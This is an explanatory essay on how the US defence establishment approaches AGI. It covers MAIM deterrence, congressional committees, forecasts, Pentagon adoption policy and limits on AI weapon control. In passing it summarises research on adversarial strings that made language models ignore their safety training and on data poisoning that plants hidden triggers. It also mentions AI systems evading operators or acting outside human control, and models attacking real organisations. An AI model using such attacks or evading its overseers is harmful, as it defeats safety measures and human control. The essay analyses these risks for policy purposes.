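Hendrycks and colleagues propose a strategy for dealing with instability. They argue that any great power would sabotage a rival's project to build a machine that could dominate it, or that might escape control and endanger everyone. If every power expects sabotage, none has much reason to try to build such a machine. They call the resulting standoff mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction, the nuclear standoff in which either side can destroy the other even after being hit first.

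Hendrycks and colleagues describe a ladder of escalation that starts with espionage. A state that had learned enough about a project could covertly degrade it, for instance by corrupting training data or causing chips to fail more often. Training runs are unpredictable even without interference, which would help hide sabotage. The next steps are open cyberattacks on cooling systems or power plants, then missile strikes on data centres, then wider hostilities. They consider missile strikes unlikely to be necessary.

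They also argue that the targeted data centres could not be protected. Data centres above ground cannot currently survive hypersonic missiles. Burying one would take three to five times as long as ordinary construction and raise the total cost to hundreds of billions of dollars, and hackers and disloyal insiders could still get at it. For the same reasons, they reject a "Manhattan Project" for superintelligence, an idea they attribute to the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress. Satellites could easily spot such a compound, and China would be unlikely to wait for the United States to finish.

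*Against racing to AGI* (2025) objects that the standoff would become dangerously unstable if AI projects became very resistant to hacking and other sabotage, because a missile strike would then be the only remaining threat. A state would have to choose between accepting a rival's superintelligence and bombing a nuclear power. Hendrycks and colleagues partly anticipate this by proposing that states agree not to fortify their data centres, much as the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty limited missile defences so that each superpower stayed vulnerable. But they also want AI companies to guard their models much better against theft, so that terrorists can't get them. Many of the measures that stop a thief would also stop a saboteur, so the two proposals are in tension.

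Dangerous AI projects are also hard to identify. A nuclear explosion is unmistakable, but a data centre training a superintelligence may look much like one running a shopping assistant. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest inspections, possibly by AI systems that could check a project without revealing its secrets to the other side. They admit that this is speculative. Until such inspections exist, a state might sabotage a harmless project or miss a dangerous one.

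### What Congress has done

Senator Mike Rounds, who chaired the subcommittee that heard Mitre, introduced *S. 2604* (2025) on July 31, 2025, four months after the hearing. The bill would have created an "Artificial General Intelligence Steering Committee" in DoD. The committee would have studied the technologies that might lead to AGI, tracked rivals' progress toward it, examined its military uses and written a strategy for adopting it. The bill also defined AGI and suggested unusual ways of paying for it, such as purchase commitments and loan guarantees.

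Congress adopted much of this plan in the annual defence policy act for fiscal 2026, which became law in December 2025. *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535* (2025) renamed the committee the "Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee" and widened its subject from AGI to systems "more advanced than any existing" ones, including those that approach or achieve AGI. Congress dropped the loan guarantees and the definition of AGI, although the section still uses the term. It added duties on governance and human control, requiring the committee to consider how commanders would keep oversight of operations that use AI and how people could override the AI. The Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026) describes the committee's task as shaping DoD's strategy for advanced AI, without mentioning AGI.

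The members are very senior. The deputy defence secretary and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff lead the committee together. They sit with the second-ranking officers of the Army, Navy, Marine Corps, Air Force, Space Force and National Guard Bureau, the under secretaries responsible for acquisition, research, intelligence and finance, and DoD's chief digital and AI officer. The secretary may add others. Congress set these dates:

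| Date | Requirement |
|---|---|
| April 1, 2026 | The secretary must have set up the committee |
| Every three months | The committee must meet at least once |
| January 31, 2027 | The deputy secretary must report its findings to Congress and publish the unclassified part |
| December 31, 2027 | The committee's authority ends |

The committee may not have met the first of these. In *The NDAA*, a commentary for the Institute for Law & AI, Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026) found no public sign as of June 30, 2026 that DoD had set up the committee or held a meeting. Either may have happened, since the law does not require DoD to announce them. But a late start would leave time for only three or four meetings before the report. The committee also has no staff or budget of its own, and Basumallik and colleagues worry that its busy members will pass the work to subordinates who can draft an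 acceptable report but can't settle disputes between the services. They see more promise in the eleven months between the report and the committee's end, if Congress keeps asking what the committee is doing.

Senator Jim Banks wrote to the defence secretary on March 3, 2026, requesting a staff briefing within 60 days and proposing questions for the committee. His office published the letter as *Banks Outlines Priorities for Pentagon’s U.S.—China AI Strategy as Tech Rivalry Intensifies* (2026). Several of his questions bear directly on MAIM, including how China might sabotage American AI development, how the United States would detect a secret Chinese data centre, and whether rapid self-improvement could give one side a lasting lead.

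In June 2026 Representative Harrigan of North Carolina proposed a larger effort for the next year's defence act. His *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (2026) would create an "AGI Preparedness Initiative" under the chief digital and AI officer. The initiative would run war games about AGI crises, write response plans and draft rules to keep dangerous systems from spreading. A separate group of analysts would watch China's progress and produce classified assessments at least once a year. Unlike the steering committee, the initiative would have dedicated technical staff, at least half of them with graduate training or equivalent experience in a relevant field. The amendment would also require DoD to assess the value of its own centralised, highly secure AGI project, which is close to the plan that Hendrycks and colleagues expect to provoke an attack. An amendment has no legal force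 when filed, because the House Rules Committee decides which amendments members may vote on, and both chambers must then agree on the final act.

### How much is known about China's intentions

The race argument assumes that China wants AGI for military purposes. Mitre told the senators that leading laboratories in the United States and China are in "hot pursuit" of AGI, and companies in both countries openly say they are pursuing it. What China's armed forces want from AGI is much less clear.

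Chinese military writers expect future wars to be "intelligentized", with AI running through sensors, command systems and weapons. China's 2019 defence white paper described intelligent warfare as on the horizon. This doesn't establish whether the military is planning for AGI, because it could put AI into all its equipment using only narrow systems. Research institutes are also weak evidence of such planning. The Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence has AGI in its name, but it is a civilian body, so its work doesn't prove that the People's Liberation Army has a plan for AGI, just as OpenAI's work doesn't prove that the Pentagon has one.

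Purchasing records are more informative because they show what the military is trying to buy. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues cite a review of Chinese procurement documents by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, which found sustained interest in detecting US ships and space assets. They also cite a 2026 investigation by three news outlets into a proposed exchange of Russian combat data from Ukraine for Chinese AI capacity. Ukrainian intelligence says the exchange has already benefited a Russian drone. Detecting ships and improving drones are specific tasks, and records like these give no positive evidence of an AGI programme, though they would not necessarily reveal a secret one.

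Some American officials have drawn strong conclusions from little evidence. In *DoD & AGI Preparedness*, Mark Beall, who formerly worked at the Pentagon, recalled watching Xi Jinping's New Year address in 2018 and noted that Pedro Domingos's *The Master Algorithm* was on the shelf behind Xi. He said the Pentagon's leaders took this as a very clear sign of the stakes. The book's presence is suggestive because it is about the search for a single algorithm that could learn anything. But it is also a popular introduction to machine learning, and owning it doesn't show that China planned to acquire such an algorithm.

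Banks's letter gives a fairer picture of the uncertainty. He asked how China's leaders think about AGI, whether they are aiming for AI that rapidly improves itself, and how the United States would know if they were close. That he put these questions to DoD in 2026 suggests the answers were not public knowledge. The questions justify spending money on intelligence, but they are not evidence that China is already racing toward an AGI weapon. American planners who assume that it is could help start such a race.

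Beall doesn't think the race to superintelligence can be won. He wants the United States to compete hard with China in ordinary military and commercial AI, but also to seek a treaty on AGI, because nobody yet knows how to control such a system reliably. His position shows that a person can consider AGI the most important problem in defence and still oppose a race to build it.

### When AGI might arrive

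Forecasts differ by decades, partly because forecasters are answering different questions. In July 2026, the forecast on Metaculus, a website that combines its users' predictions, was August 2028 for a "weakly general" AI system. Such a system must, among other things, pass for a human in conversation, score well on a mathematics exam and succeed at an old video game. The forecast for the first full "general AI system", which must also be able to assemble a complicated model car, was October 2032. Neither test has much to do with war, although assembling the car requires handling physical objects.

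The Forecasting Research Institute (2026), in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, used a much higher standard, requiring AI to outperform the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system existed. Assuming this happens, the experts' median date was 2050, while forecasters with strong records gave 2047. People planning for 2032 and people planning for 2050 may therefore disagree less about technology than it appears, because they may define AGI differently.

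Tkeshelashvili and colleagues surveyed people closer to defence. The Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, ran the survey between April 30 and July 15, 2026, and 111 people completed it. Of these, 87% had worked or were working for the US government. Nearly half were serving or had served in DoD, according to DiMolfetta (2026), in *Dozens of current, former officials see at least a 10% chance humans...* Most respondents expected "AGI-like" systems, 63% by 2032 and 80% by 2035. The median respondent put the chance of AI operating outside human control within ten years at 33%, but there was little agreement, with the middle half of the answers ranging from 15% to 75%.

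The survey is good evidence that early dates are now a respectable opinion among people who work on national security, but it can't show what US officials in general believe. Even a random sample of 111 would have a margin of error of about nine percentage points on the 63% figure. This sample was not random, because the institute sought out people with relevant experience, and more than 93% of them had worked on AI policy, risk or strategy. Such people know more about AI than most officials, but many chose the field because they already thought AI was important. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns about the dangers of advanced AI, also supported the survey. But the survey closed before OpenAI and Anthropic published accounts of their models attacking real systems, so alarm at those reports can't explain the answers.

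Given a choice, the respondents would not have made general-purpose, highly autonomous systems a priority. They preferred to give safety more weight relative to speed, and they did not conclude that the United States should hurry. The Pentagon's January 2026 AI strategy, by contrast, leans toward speed.

### Planning for something nobody has defined

A critic can fairly object that DoD cannot plan for a thing it hasn't defined. A programme manager can't write a contract for it, a tester can't say whether a system has reached it, and an analyst can't report how close China is. MAIM has the same trouble, because a threat to sabotage any project that gets too close to superintelligence deters nobody unless both sides know what "too close" means. When DefenseScoop, in *NDAA would mandate new DOD steering committee on artificial general intelligence*, reported on the draft of section 1535, it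 gave readers a definition from IBM, as the bill had none. The available definitions vary a lot:

| Source | Standard the machine must meet | Range of tasks |
|---|---|---|
| S. 2604 | Match or exceed human intelligence | Most cognitive tasks |
| Section 1535 | None given | None given |
| Harrigan's amendment | Match or exceed human experts | Many domains, including cyberattack, persuasion and self-improvement |
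| Mitre | Human level or above | Many cognitive tasks |
| IBM, in DefenseScoop | Match or exceed human cognitive abilities | Any task |
| Zweibelson | Greatly exceed human cognitive abilities | All relevant or useful domains |

The steering committee could satisfy section 1535 with any of these definitions, so its members could disagree about AGI without misreading the law. One member might argue from Mitre's wording that AGI has already arrived, while another could use IBM's to conclude that DoD has plenty of time because machines still do a single task badly.

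Defenders of early planning can reply that DoD only needs to settle which abilities would force it to act, not what AGI is. Harrigan's amendment includes a general definition but also directs DoD to describe several tiers of AGI by what systems can do, in areas such as cyberattack, strategic deception, autonomy and weapons research. Testers can check, for example, whether a model can break into a well-defended military network without help, and DoD can base plans on the results. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial General Intelligence and Global Risk* (2026) reports on a forum at the US Capitol that took a similar approach, discussing warning signs and "no-regrets" steps, which are worth taking however fast AI develops.

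Exercises can also work without an exact definition of AGI. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes RAND's "Day After AGI" series, in which participants face an acute national crisis that is also a sign of progress toward a much more powerful kind of AI. A simulated national security adviser leads the discussion of what the crisis means. The players must decide how to respond, and they can do so without agreeing on whether the event counts as AGI.

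This reply is convincing, but it makes the word "AGI" less important. Once DoD has separate plans for AI that breaks into networks, AI that designs weapons and AI that evades its operators, it is planning for particular abilities, some of which may arrive in systems that nobody would call general. The idea of AGI adds the possibility that these abilities arrive together, in one model that its owner can copy overnight. Offices that are each prepared for one ability could still be unprepared for all of them at once.

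## The view that narrow systems and faster adoption matter more than AGI

Many researchers and officials think armed forces have more to gain from software that already exists than from preparing for AGI. They expect most of the advantage to go to whichever side gets working tools to its units, connects those tools to its data and changes how it fights. Someone can hold this view and still think AGI is possible, as long as they expect it to be far enough away, or gradual enough in its effects, for ordinary adoption to matter more.

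Small attack drones in Ukraine show how useful a narrow system can be. In ChinaTalk's interview *AGI and the Future of Warfare*, The Economist's defence editor Shashank Joshi passed on what drone operators had told him. An elite pilot may hit with 70 to 75% of drones, but an average one manages perhaps 15 to 20%, partly because jamming can cut the signal. Software can recognise the target and steer the last few hundred metres, or sometimes the last two kilometres, and to do this it only has to follow an object in a video. With it, the hit rate was above 80% after about 30 minutes of training. At these rates, an average pilot needs five to seven drones per hit without the software and about 1.25 with it. Joshi was describing the products of companies and groups that build such systems, not an independent trial, but even a much smaller improvement would matter to an army short of trained pilots.

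Michael Horowitz, a University of Pennsylvania professor who worked on emerging military capabilities in the Biden administration's Pentagon, said in the same interview that people who expect AGI to transform war often treat a technical breakthrough as if it were adoption by a government. He thinks the history of military innovation shows otherwise. He worries that American companies will lead the world in AI while old budgeting rules and bureaucracy hold the US government back, and that China will use the same technology sooner despite getting it later.

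A country with weaker military software can gain more from it than a rival with better software if more of its units use it. Suppose one country has software that makes a unit 50% more effective, but only 10% of its units use it. Its whole force becomes 5% more effective. If a rival's software adds only 20% but 60% of its units use it, the rival gains 12%.

This arithmetic doesn't apply to a capability that a small team can use on behalf of everyone. One office could launch the "splendid first cyber strike" that Jim Mitre of RAND described to the Senate, and its effect wouldn't depend on how many infantry battalions had adopted AI. The case for adoption is therefore strong for drones, logistics and intelligence analysis, but weaker for the sudden breakthroughs that most worry people who plan for AGI.

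### The Pentagon's four questions

JASON gave this view its most detailed early support. The Pentagon's research and engineering office, which had argued in its statement of work that DoD needed a science of general intelligence, sponsored the panel's 2017 study. Over three days in June and July 2016, the panel heard from 17 speakers, mostly academics, with others from Google, DARPA and the military laboratories. It received no briefings on systems that DoD was developing, so its report was a judgement on the science rather than on any weapon. The office had asked four questions about general intelligence:

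| What the Pentagon asked | What the panel answered |
|---|---|
| Have researchers made the breakthroughs that a machine needs to acquire knowledge in general? | Generally no. Progress was enormous but still specific to each domain. |
| Can they create elements of general intelligence for reasoning, planning and solving problems in open, uncertain settings? | Deep learning worked in some partly known settings, notably city driving, but not because anyone had created elements of general intelligence. |
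| Do they understand human social thinking well enough to build machines that users trust, and that represent users' goals and plans? | No on trust. There was considerable potential on goals and plans. |
| Can people trust AI agents to perform correctly, and check this beforehand? | Methods for checking were immature. |

JASON called AGI "at most a small part of AI's relevance to the DoD mission". It thought software that helps people do their jobs better was more promising and closer to use. It therefore advised DoD to keep its spending on AGI "modest" and put significant money into helping people perform better. The panel also recommended funding the fastest-moving fields of AI, saving and labelling operational data, giving researchers shared computing power, looking for uses of AI in small embedded devices, and developing AI engineering as a discipline.

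### The missing "ilities"

The panel wanted that discipline because deep learning was weak in the qualities engineers call the "ilities". JASON listed reliability, maintainability, accountability, verifiability and the ability to evolve, along with how easily people can debug or attack a system. It warned that this weakness could block military use, particularly in lethal systems.

The panel thought the weakness might be intrinsic to neural networks. Training a network means setting millions or billions of numerical weights, whose values depend on the examples, their order and the training method. Two networks trained differently for the same job end up with different weights, and will probably give different outputs in rare cases. Nobody can tell from the weights what a network will do with every possible input.

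A picture of 1,000 by 1,000 pixels in three colours consists of three million numbers, so even a tiny change to each number can add up to a large change in the network's answer. JASON illustrated this with a network that identified a photograph of a panda with 57.7% confidence. Researchers calculated a pattern v that pointed from "panda" toward "gibbon" and added a faint trace of it to the original picture x:

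x′ = x + 0.007v

The new picture still looks like the same panda to a person, but the network identified it as a gibbon with 99.3% confidence. The panel concluded that a network working with so many numbers will always misclassify some inputs, which is acceptable on a photo website but probably not in a weapon.

JASON compared AI with other engineering fields using computer scientist Mary Shaw's account of how such fields mature. In her account, a field starts as a craft, becomes a commercial business that relies on trial and error, and turns into professional engineering once it has a science behind it. The panel placed AI early in the commercial stage. As a partial remedy, it suggested making the neural network one component of a larger system in which other parts supervise it. It also wanted testers to look for unexpected failures beyond the conditions a system was built for.

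### How the study has aged

The panel's most doubtful judgement is that the technologies behind the AI boom "may impact AGI only modestly". Five months after the report came out, researchers at Google published the transformer, the design behind most later language models. These models are deep networks trained on enormous amounts of data, the approach the panel was describing. If generality means the range of tasks a system can do, deep learning has affected it a great deal. The panel's judgement is easier to defend by its other standard for AGI, the ability to set independent goals, because people still give these models their overall aims.

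In its discussion of the accordion player, JASON conceded that enough data might allow deep learning to close the apparent gap. That remark has proved more accurate than the report's main judgement. The advice to spend little on AGI probably did DoD no great harm, because companies paid for the advance and JASON had also told DoD to invest in deep learning. But a planner who concluded from the report that narrow and general AI were separate lines of research would have been badly surprised by what followed.

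JASON was too optimistic about self-driving cars. It wrote that policy was delaying them more than technology was, but companies spent years on further technical work before offering driverless rides in a few cities. The panel was more cautious about military vehicles, which it expected to require at least a decade of difficult engineering.

The finding on weak reliability has held in part. Current models make far fewer mistakes on many tasks than the networks of 2017 did, but it is still hard to show beforehand how often a model will fail in new conditions. The reason is much the same as before, since models have even more weights and the possible inputs now include anything a person can type. Even the developers did not foresee their models' attacks on real organisations in the summer of 2026. The panel's concern about verification therefore looks at least as strong as it did in 2017, although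 its claim that the problem may be intrinsic remains unproven.

### The case against chasing AGI

In 2025, Horowitz returned to the argument with Lauren Kahn, another researcher on military AI, in *The Cost of the AGI Delusion*. They object that an AGI race has no known finish line because there is no agreed definition of AGI. They also doubt that the winner could keep its advantage. For example, the German engineer Nicholas Otto invented the modern combustion engine in 1876, but the most prominent early leader in cars was Ford, an American company that owed its position to better production rather than better engines.

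Horowitz and Kahn want the United States to treat AI competition with China as a marathon. They recommend training government employees in AI, including about people's tendency to trust it too much, and spending billions of dollars on procurement, especially at the Pentagon. They note that China also invests in AGI but puts more emphasis on applying the AI it already has, and plans for widespread use across industries by 2027. That plan gives little indication of whether the Chinese military is adopting AI quickly, which is harder to see from outside.

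Some of Horowitz and Kahn's evidence is out of date. They described the leading models of 2025 as having shallow reasoning and poor long-term memory, and treated GPT-5 as a normal advance rather than a breakthrough. Models have improved at reasoning since then. They also cite estimates that more than 80% of AI projects deliver no results and that 88% of pilot projects never reach production. They think government can help by showing how to integrate AI into a large organisation. But these figures also partly weaken their case, because if most attempts fail, a department that simply adopts AI faster may pay for more failures.

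The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor question whether AGI would matter much on the day it arrived. A summary from Harvard's Berkman Klein Center (2025) quotes them as calling it "seductive but misguided" to treat AGI as a milestone. They argue that AGI is not a threshold anyone can act on, and that large effects depend on diffusion, the long process by which a technology spreads through the organisations that use it, rather than on sudden breakthroughs. For a military planning tool, diffusion would involve approving it for a secret network, connecting it to maps and supply records, training staffs and rewriting procedures. A better model could speed up some of this work, such as writing the software that connects the databases, but a commander would still need time to learn when to trust the tool.

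Washington think tanks have made similar arguments. *Stop Obsessing Over AGI* (2025), a commentary from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), praised the White House's AI Action Plan for leaving the term out. Another CNAS commentary (2025), published nine days earlier, argued that the United States wouldn't win the competition with China just because its models scored higher on benchmarks.

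If diffusion is slow, a rival also has less reason to attack an AGI project. Horowitz told ChinaTalk that such an attack makes sense only if AGI is a distinct point at which capability jumps suddenly, if coming second is worthless, and if the attacker knows what to hit and when. He doubts all three. A nuclear-armed state that was even slightly unsure about them could wait and try to catch up. This is a good argument against a surprise war over AGI, but a weaker one against covert sabotage, which is a much smaller commitment and doesn't require the same certainty.

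### "Speed wins"

Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth made rapid adoption official policy on January 9, 2026, in an AI strategy for DoD, which the administration calls the Department of War (2026). It was one of three coordinated memoranda from that day, according to Holland & Knight's *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* (2026), a law firm's guide for defence contractors. Hegseth wants an "AI-first" force that redesigns its procedures around AI instead of adding AI to old ones. The public text never mentions AGI. It sets up seven projects, each under a single accountable leader who must report progress monthly:

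| Project | Purpose |
|---|---|
| Swarm Forge | Elite combat units and technology companies try out new ways of fighting with and against AI |
| Agent Network | Agents help manage battles and support decisions, from campaign planning to "kill chain execution" |
| Ender's Foundry | Faster simulation, to keep ahead of rivals that use AI |
| Open Arsenal | Technical intelligence leads to new weapons "in hours not years" |
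| Project Grant | Deterrence relies on "dynamic pressure" instead of fixed postures |
| GenAI.mil | Commercial models for three million civilian and military personnel |
| Enterprise Agents | A method for building and deploying agents in office work |

"Kill chain" is military jargon for the steps from finding a target to striking it.

Hegseth's reasoning, under the heading "Speed Wins", is that military AI will be a race for the foreseeable future, so the side that learns and updates fastest will win. He concludes that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", where alignment presumably means how well a model does what people intend. He doesn't estimate either risk. If DoD fields a system t months early and gains g from each month of use, but haste adds Δp to the chance of a serious failure that would cost L, then the early start is worthwhile when

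g × t > Δp × L

L is small for a program that fills in travel claims, and Hegseth is very likely right about that case, but for an agent that takes part in a strike, L could include the deaths of civilians or friendly troops. The balance therefore depends on the use, yet the Department of War memorandum ranks the risks the same way for everything from paperwork to kill chains.

Hegseth also ordered his AI office to make the latest models available to DoD within 30 days of their public release, and made this a main criterion for buying them. Part of this order follows JASON's advice, since the panel had warned that AI models need regular retraining and that the Pentagon's buying process would have to accommodate this. But the strategy also lists testing and certification among the processes where officials must remove "blockers", and creates a board that can waive any requirement not set by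 law. If a thorough test takes two months and a new model arrives every month, troops will have stopped using each model by the time its test results are ready. DoD would need much faster tests to satisfy both Hegseth and the panel.

People who favour faster adoption disagree about whether the military needs the newest models. A commentary in The Cipher Brief argues that the US military needs models that suit the task and have been tested, certified and built into working systems, rather than the latest or best ones. By that standard, an older, proven model may be a better purchase than a newly released one.

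### How far GenAI.mil and Maven have spread

The adoption drive has attracted many users. DoD launched GenAI.mil, which offers commercial AI models to its staff, in December 2025, the month before the strategy, according to GovCIO Media & Research's *Hegseth Unveils ‘Wartime Footing’ for Military AI in Strategy Document*. On May 14, 2026, Cameron Stanley, who runs the Pentagon's digital and AI office, reported to a House subcommittee more than 1.2 million users, about 40% of DoD's personnel, and more than 60,000 AI agents (Stanley, 2026, *Written Statement for the Record*).

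Stanley didn't define a user, who might be an analyst working with the models all day or a clerk who logged in once, so his figures may still be consistent with slow diffusion. More than 30,000 people had received training, or roughly one for every 40 users. He said the agents improve effectiveness and reduce costs, but gave no measurements. One of their uses is immediate guidance on the law of armed conflict, where a wrong answer could contribute to an unlawful attack, so it would be more useful to know how many answers are correct than how many agents there are.

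Project Maven, which DoD started in 2017, has a longer record. It was meant to help intelligence analysts who spent up to 16 hours a day watching drone video. Engineers built models for the narrow task of flagging objects of interest. According to Stanley, the models worked but weren't enough, because analysts still had to move between eight unconnected screens and paste their findings into slides. The team then placed engineers alongside military users and built the software around the users' work. The resulting Maven Smart System now has more than 50,000 users. Maven is probably the best American evidence for the adoption view, since better vision models alone would have left the analysts with the same eight screens.

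Stanley told Congress that Maven and a related data platform had enabled US forces to strike more than 13,000 targets in a few weeks of Operation Epic Fury, the 2026 campaign against Iran. He also said they had cut targeting timelines "from days into seconds". Later in the same statement, he said the time needed to synchronise targeting in the region had fallen from weeks to hours. The two figures may refer to different steps, but he didn't explain which.

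The number of targets reflects how heavily US forces used Maven, but it can't establish how much Maven added, because the total also depends on aircraft, munitions and orders. To measure that, DoD would have to compare Maven with other ways of planning similar strikes and count how often each led to an attack on the wrong target. Stanley provided neither a comparison nor an error rate, though he told the subcommittee that the question was no longer whether such systems work but how to extend them to three million users.

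Hegseth's strategy may make this gap worse because it requires officials to base future funding mainly on usage and "mission impact". Usage is easier to count than impact, so a programme manager who wants to keep a budget has good reason to maximise logins.

### When adoption means adopting general-purpose models

In 2017 the JASON panel could recommend practical AI over general AI because the two seemed separate. The adoption drive of 2026 relies heavily on general-purpose models, so an official can dismiss AGI as a distraction and still buy the most general software on the market. GenAI.mil offers the same broad systems that companies are developing in pursuit of AGI, and Agent Network would extend the use of agents from planning to strikes.

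DoD may also do more than buy it. Stanley described plans for national computing centres of more than 100 megawatts to train "the largest, most complex foundational AI models" on classified data. He presented the centres as infrastructure for adoption, and said in the same statement that his office should use commercial innovation rather than compete with it. But a project to build AGI would need much the same buildings, chips and data.

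The two groups also overlap. Horowitz and Kahn say that officials should keep thinking about AGI and that some good adoption policies will also bring more advanced systems sooner. Horowitz and Mitre were both among the editors of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (September 2025), by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues. Richard Danzig, a former navy secretary who sits on RAND's board, criticised slow adaptation to AI in ChinaTalk's *Richard Danzig on AI and Cyber*, and warned against relying on a future "messianic" AGI. The camps still disagree about whether DoD should prepare for a sudden jump in what AI can do or for steady improvement that it can absorb as it happens.

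People who plan for AGI can reply that the practices DoD adopts now will carry over to much stronger systems later. Under the 30-day rule, a model that met every definition of AGI could be on military networks a month after its release without anyone deciding that it needed special treatment. Hegseth has also ordered DoD to put "any lawful use" terms into its AI contracts, so a company that sold such a model on those terms couldn't forbid lawful uses it considered unsafe. Staff habits would carry over too, since an officer who has stopped checking a weak model is unlikely to start again when a better one replaces it. Kahn herself takes up this problem of cognitive offloading, or letting a tool do some of one's thinking, in *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* (2025).

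This reply is persuasive about contracts and waivers, which stay in force until somebody changes them. It is less certain to hold for people, who can also learn caution from early use. Staff who have caught a model inventing a supply depot will probably check the depots that the next model lists, if they have time and somewhere to report mistakes.

The race argument may have encouraged the habits that worry AGI planners. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) argues that AI technologists have used an arms race and speculative existential risks to discard safety thresholds that date from the nuclear age. Hegseth's case for speed rests on the race with rivals and doesn't depend on AGI, but officials who believe the winner of that race will dominate the world have even less patience for a two-month test.

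## The view that general-purpose models should not control the use of force

People can support wide use of general-purpose models in the Pentagon and still oppose letting them control weapons. Those who hold this view accept that the models are broad and improving. They argue that breadth itself makes a model less fit for lethal authority, because it is hard to establish beforehand how a model will behave when it can do tasks as different as translating a letter and planning a river crossing. For decades, DARPA officials argued nearly the reverse, that machines needed broader intelligence before anyone could depend on them.

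The objection applies to models that select targets, decide to attack or guide weapons without a person's approval. It applies less directly to models that draft plans. Wood and colleagues point out that one can rarely tell from a system alone whether its use is permissible, because the context and the limits on its use usually matter more.

### No full specification to test against

Missy Cummings, an engineering professor at George Mason University and former US Navy fighter pilot, calls for a complete ban in *Prohibiting Generative AI in Any Form of Weapon Control* (2025). She is concerned about the models' reliability, especially their tendency to hallucinate, or produce false output as confidently as true output. The falling error rates that defenders of the models can cite are useful to a commander only if testers measured them in conditions like the ones the weapon will face.

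Testers therefore need a specification, a statement of what the system must do and in what conditions. A close-in gun has one, covering objects of certain speeds that approach within a certain range. If a system fails on a fraction p of occasions, the chance that it passes n independent trials without a failure is (1 − p)^n. That chance drops to 5% when

n ≈ 3 / p

A system must complete about 30,000 trials without a failure to show with 95% confidence that it fails less than once in 10,000 trials. This assumes that the trials are a fair sample of real use. Nobody can draw such a sample for a general-purpose model with an open-ended job, because people buy it to handle requests that nobody listed in advance. The trials must also start again for each new version, and Hegseth wants new models in use within 30 days of release.

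DoD could respond by giving the model one fixed job, such as classifying vehicles, and a short list of permitted answers. Testers could then treat it much like a narrow system. Congress has moved in this direction by requiring DoD to write a standard framework for assessing AI models, with more scrutiny for riskier uses. According to Basumallik and colleagues, the framework isn't due until June 2027, and DoD has until January 2028 to assess its major systems. "Major" means at least 500 users a year, so the requirement might not cover a model that helps a small crew fire weapons. Fixing the job is still the best answer to the testing problem, although it gives up most of the flexibility that made the model attractive.

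Another reply is that nobody can test a lieutenant against a full specification either. People tire, panic and misread screens. In 1988 the crew of the USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner with 290 people aboard because they took it for an attacking fighter, although the ship's own system had recorded that it was climbing. Armed forces still trust people, partly because they have long experience of how people fail, and partly because other officers usually don't share one officer's mistake, whereas copies of a model can. If 1,000 people each have an independent 1% chance of misjudging a certain scene, about ten of them will get it wrong. If 1,000 copies of a model share a blind spot that appears in 1% of scenes, the average number of errors is the same, but usually none of the copies will be wrong and occasionally all 1,000 will be.

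### Weaknesses that an enemy can study

In *Mind the Gap* (2024), Heidy Khlaaf, Sarah Myers West and Meredith Whittaker examine the use of commercial foundation models, the large models that companies build their products on, in intelligence, surveillance and targeting. They argue that debate about dangerous AI has focused on hypothetical help with chemical, biological and nuclear weapons and neglected military uses that already put civilians at risk. They argue that using these models in military systems gives attackers new ways to compromise those systems. The models also contain personal information that people never offered for military use, and an adversary with the same commercial model could use that information for targeting too. Khlaaf, West and Whittaker conclude that it may be necessary to keep both military AI and personal data separate from commercial models. Khlaaf and West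 returned to the subject in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*.

Experiments on civilian language models support the security part of their argument. In *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (2023), Zou, Wang and colleagues used openly available models to find strings of characters that made the models ignore their safety training. Many of the strings also worked on commercial chatbots whose inner workings the researchers couldn't see. An enemy might likewise develop an attack on a public model and then use it against a related military one.

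An enemy could also plant material on the web and wait for a company to collect it as training data. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, found that about 250 doctored documents were enough to give a model a hidden trigger, and that larger models didn't need many more. The trigger in their main test only made the model produce gibberish, and the models were much smaller than today's leading ones. Making a model misidentify one army's trucks while passing every other test would be harder. Still, the result gives reason to doubt that a model's size protects it.

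Narrow systems have weaknesses too. The radar in DARPA's 1983 story failed because the enemy owned the same radar and had worked out how to confuse it. In 2003 an American Patriot battery mistook a returning British Tornado for an anti-radar missile and shot it down, killing both crew members. So keeping general-purpose models out of weapons wouldn't make weapons safe from deception or error. But flaws are easier to find in a commercial model, because anyone with an internet connection can question it thousands of times a day, whereas an enemy has to buy or capture a radar to test it. DoD could train its own model on secret data, but a model with broad knowledge needs an enormous amount of text, and most of that text is public.

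### Judgements that the law gives to people

The law of armed conflict requires attackers to distinguish fighters and military objects from civilians and civilian objects. Its proportionality rule also forbids an attack if the civilian harm they expect would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage they anticipate. Software can estimate how many people are in a building, but there is no formula for weighing their lives against military advantage, so someone has to judge whether the harm would be excessive.

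Few lawyers dispute that these duties belong to people. DoD's *Law of War Manual* states that the rules on attacks bind persons rather than weapons. Lawyers disagree about when a person must make the judgement. On DoD's approach, a commander can make it when deciding to use a weapon, which may then select targets within limits the commander has set. If a commander approves attacks on vehicles along a road at six in the morning and a line of refugees arrives at seven, the original judgement is out of date, and either a person or the machine has to notice. A more versatile machine can be sent on longer missions over wider areas, which leaves more such changes for the machine to notice.

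The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), a humanitarian organisation with a formal role under the Geneva Conventions, wants a treaty to limit that gap. Under the position it set out in 2021 and has since repeated, states would ban autonomous weapons that target people and those whose effects people cannot adequately understand, predict and explain. They would limit the targets of other autonomous weapons, the area and duration of their use, and the situations in which forces may use them. A human would have to be able to supervise these weapons and switch them off in time. In 2023 the ICRC's president and the UN secretary-general asked states to conclude a treaty by 2026.

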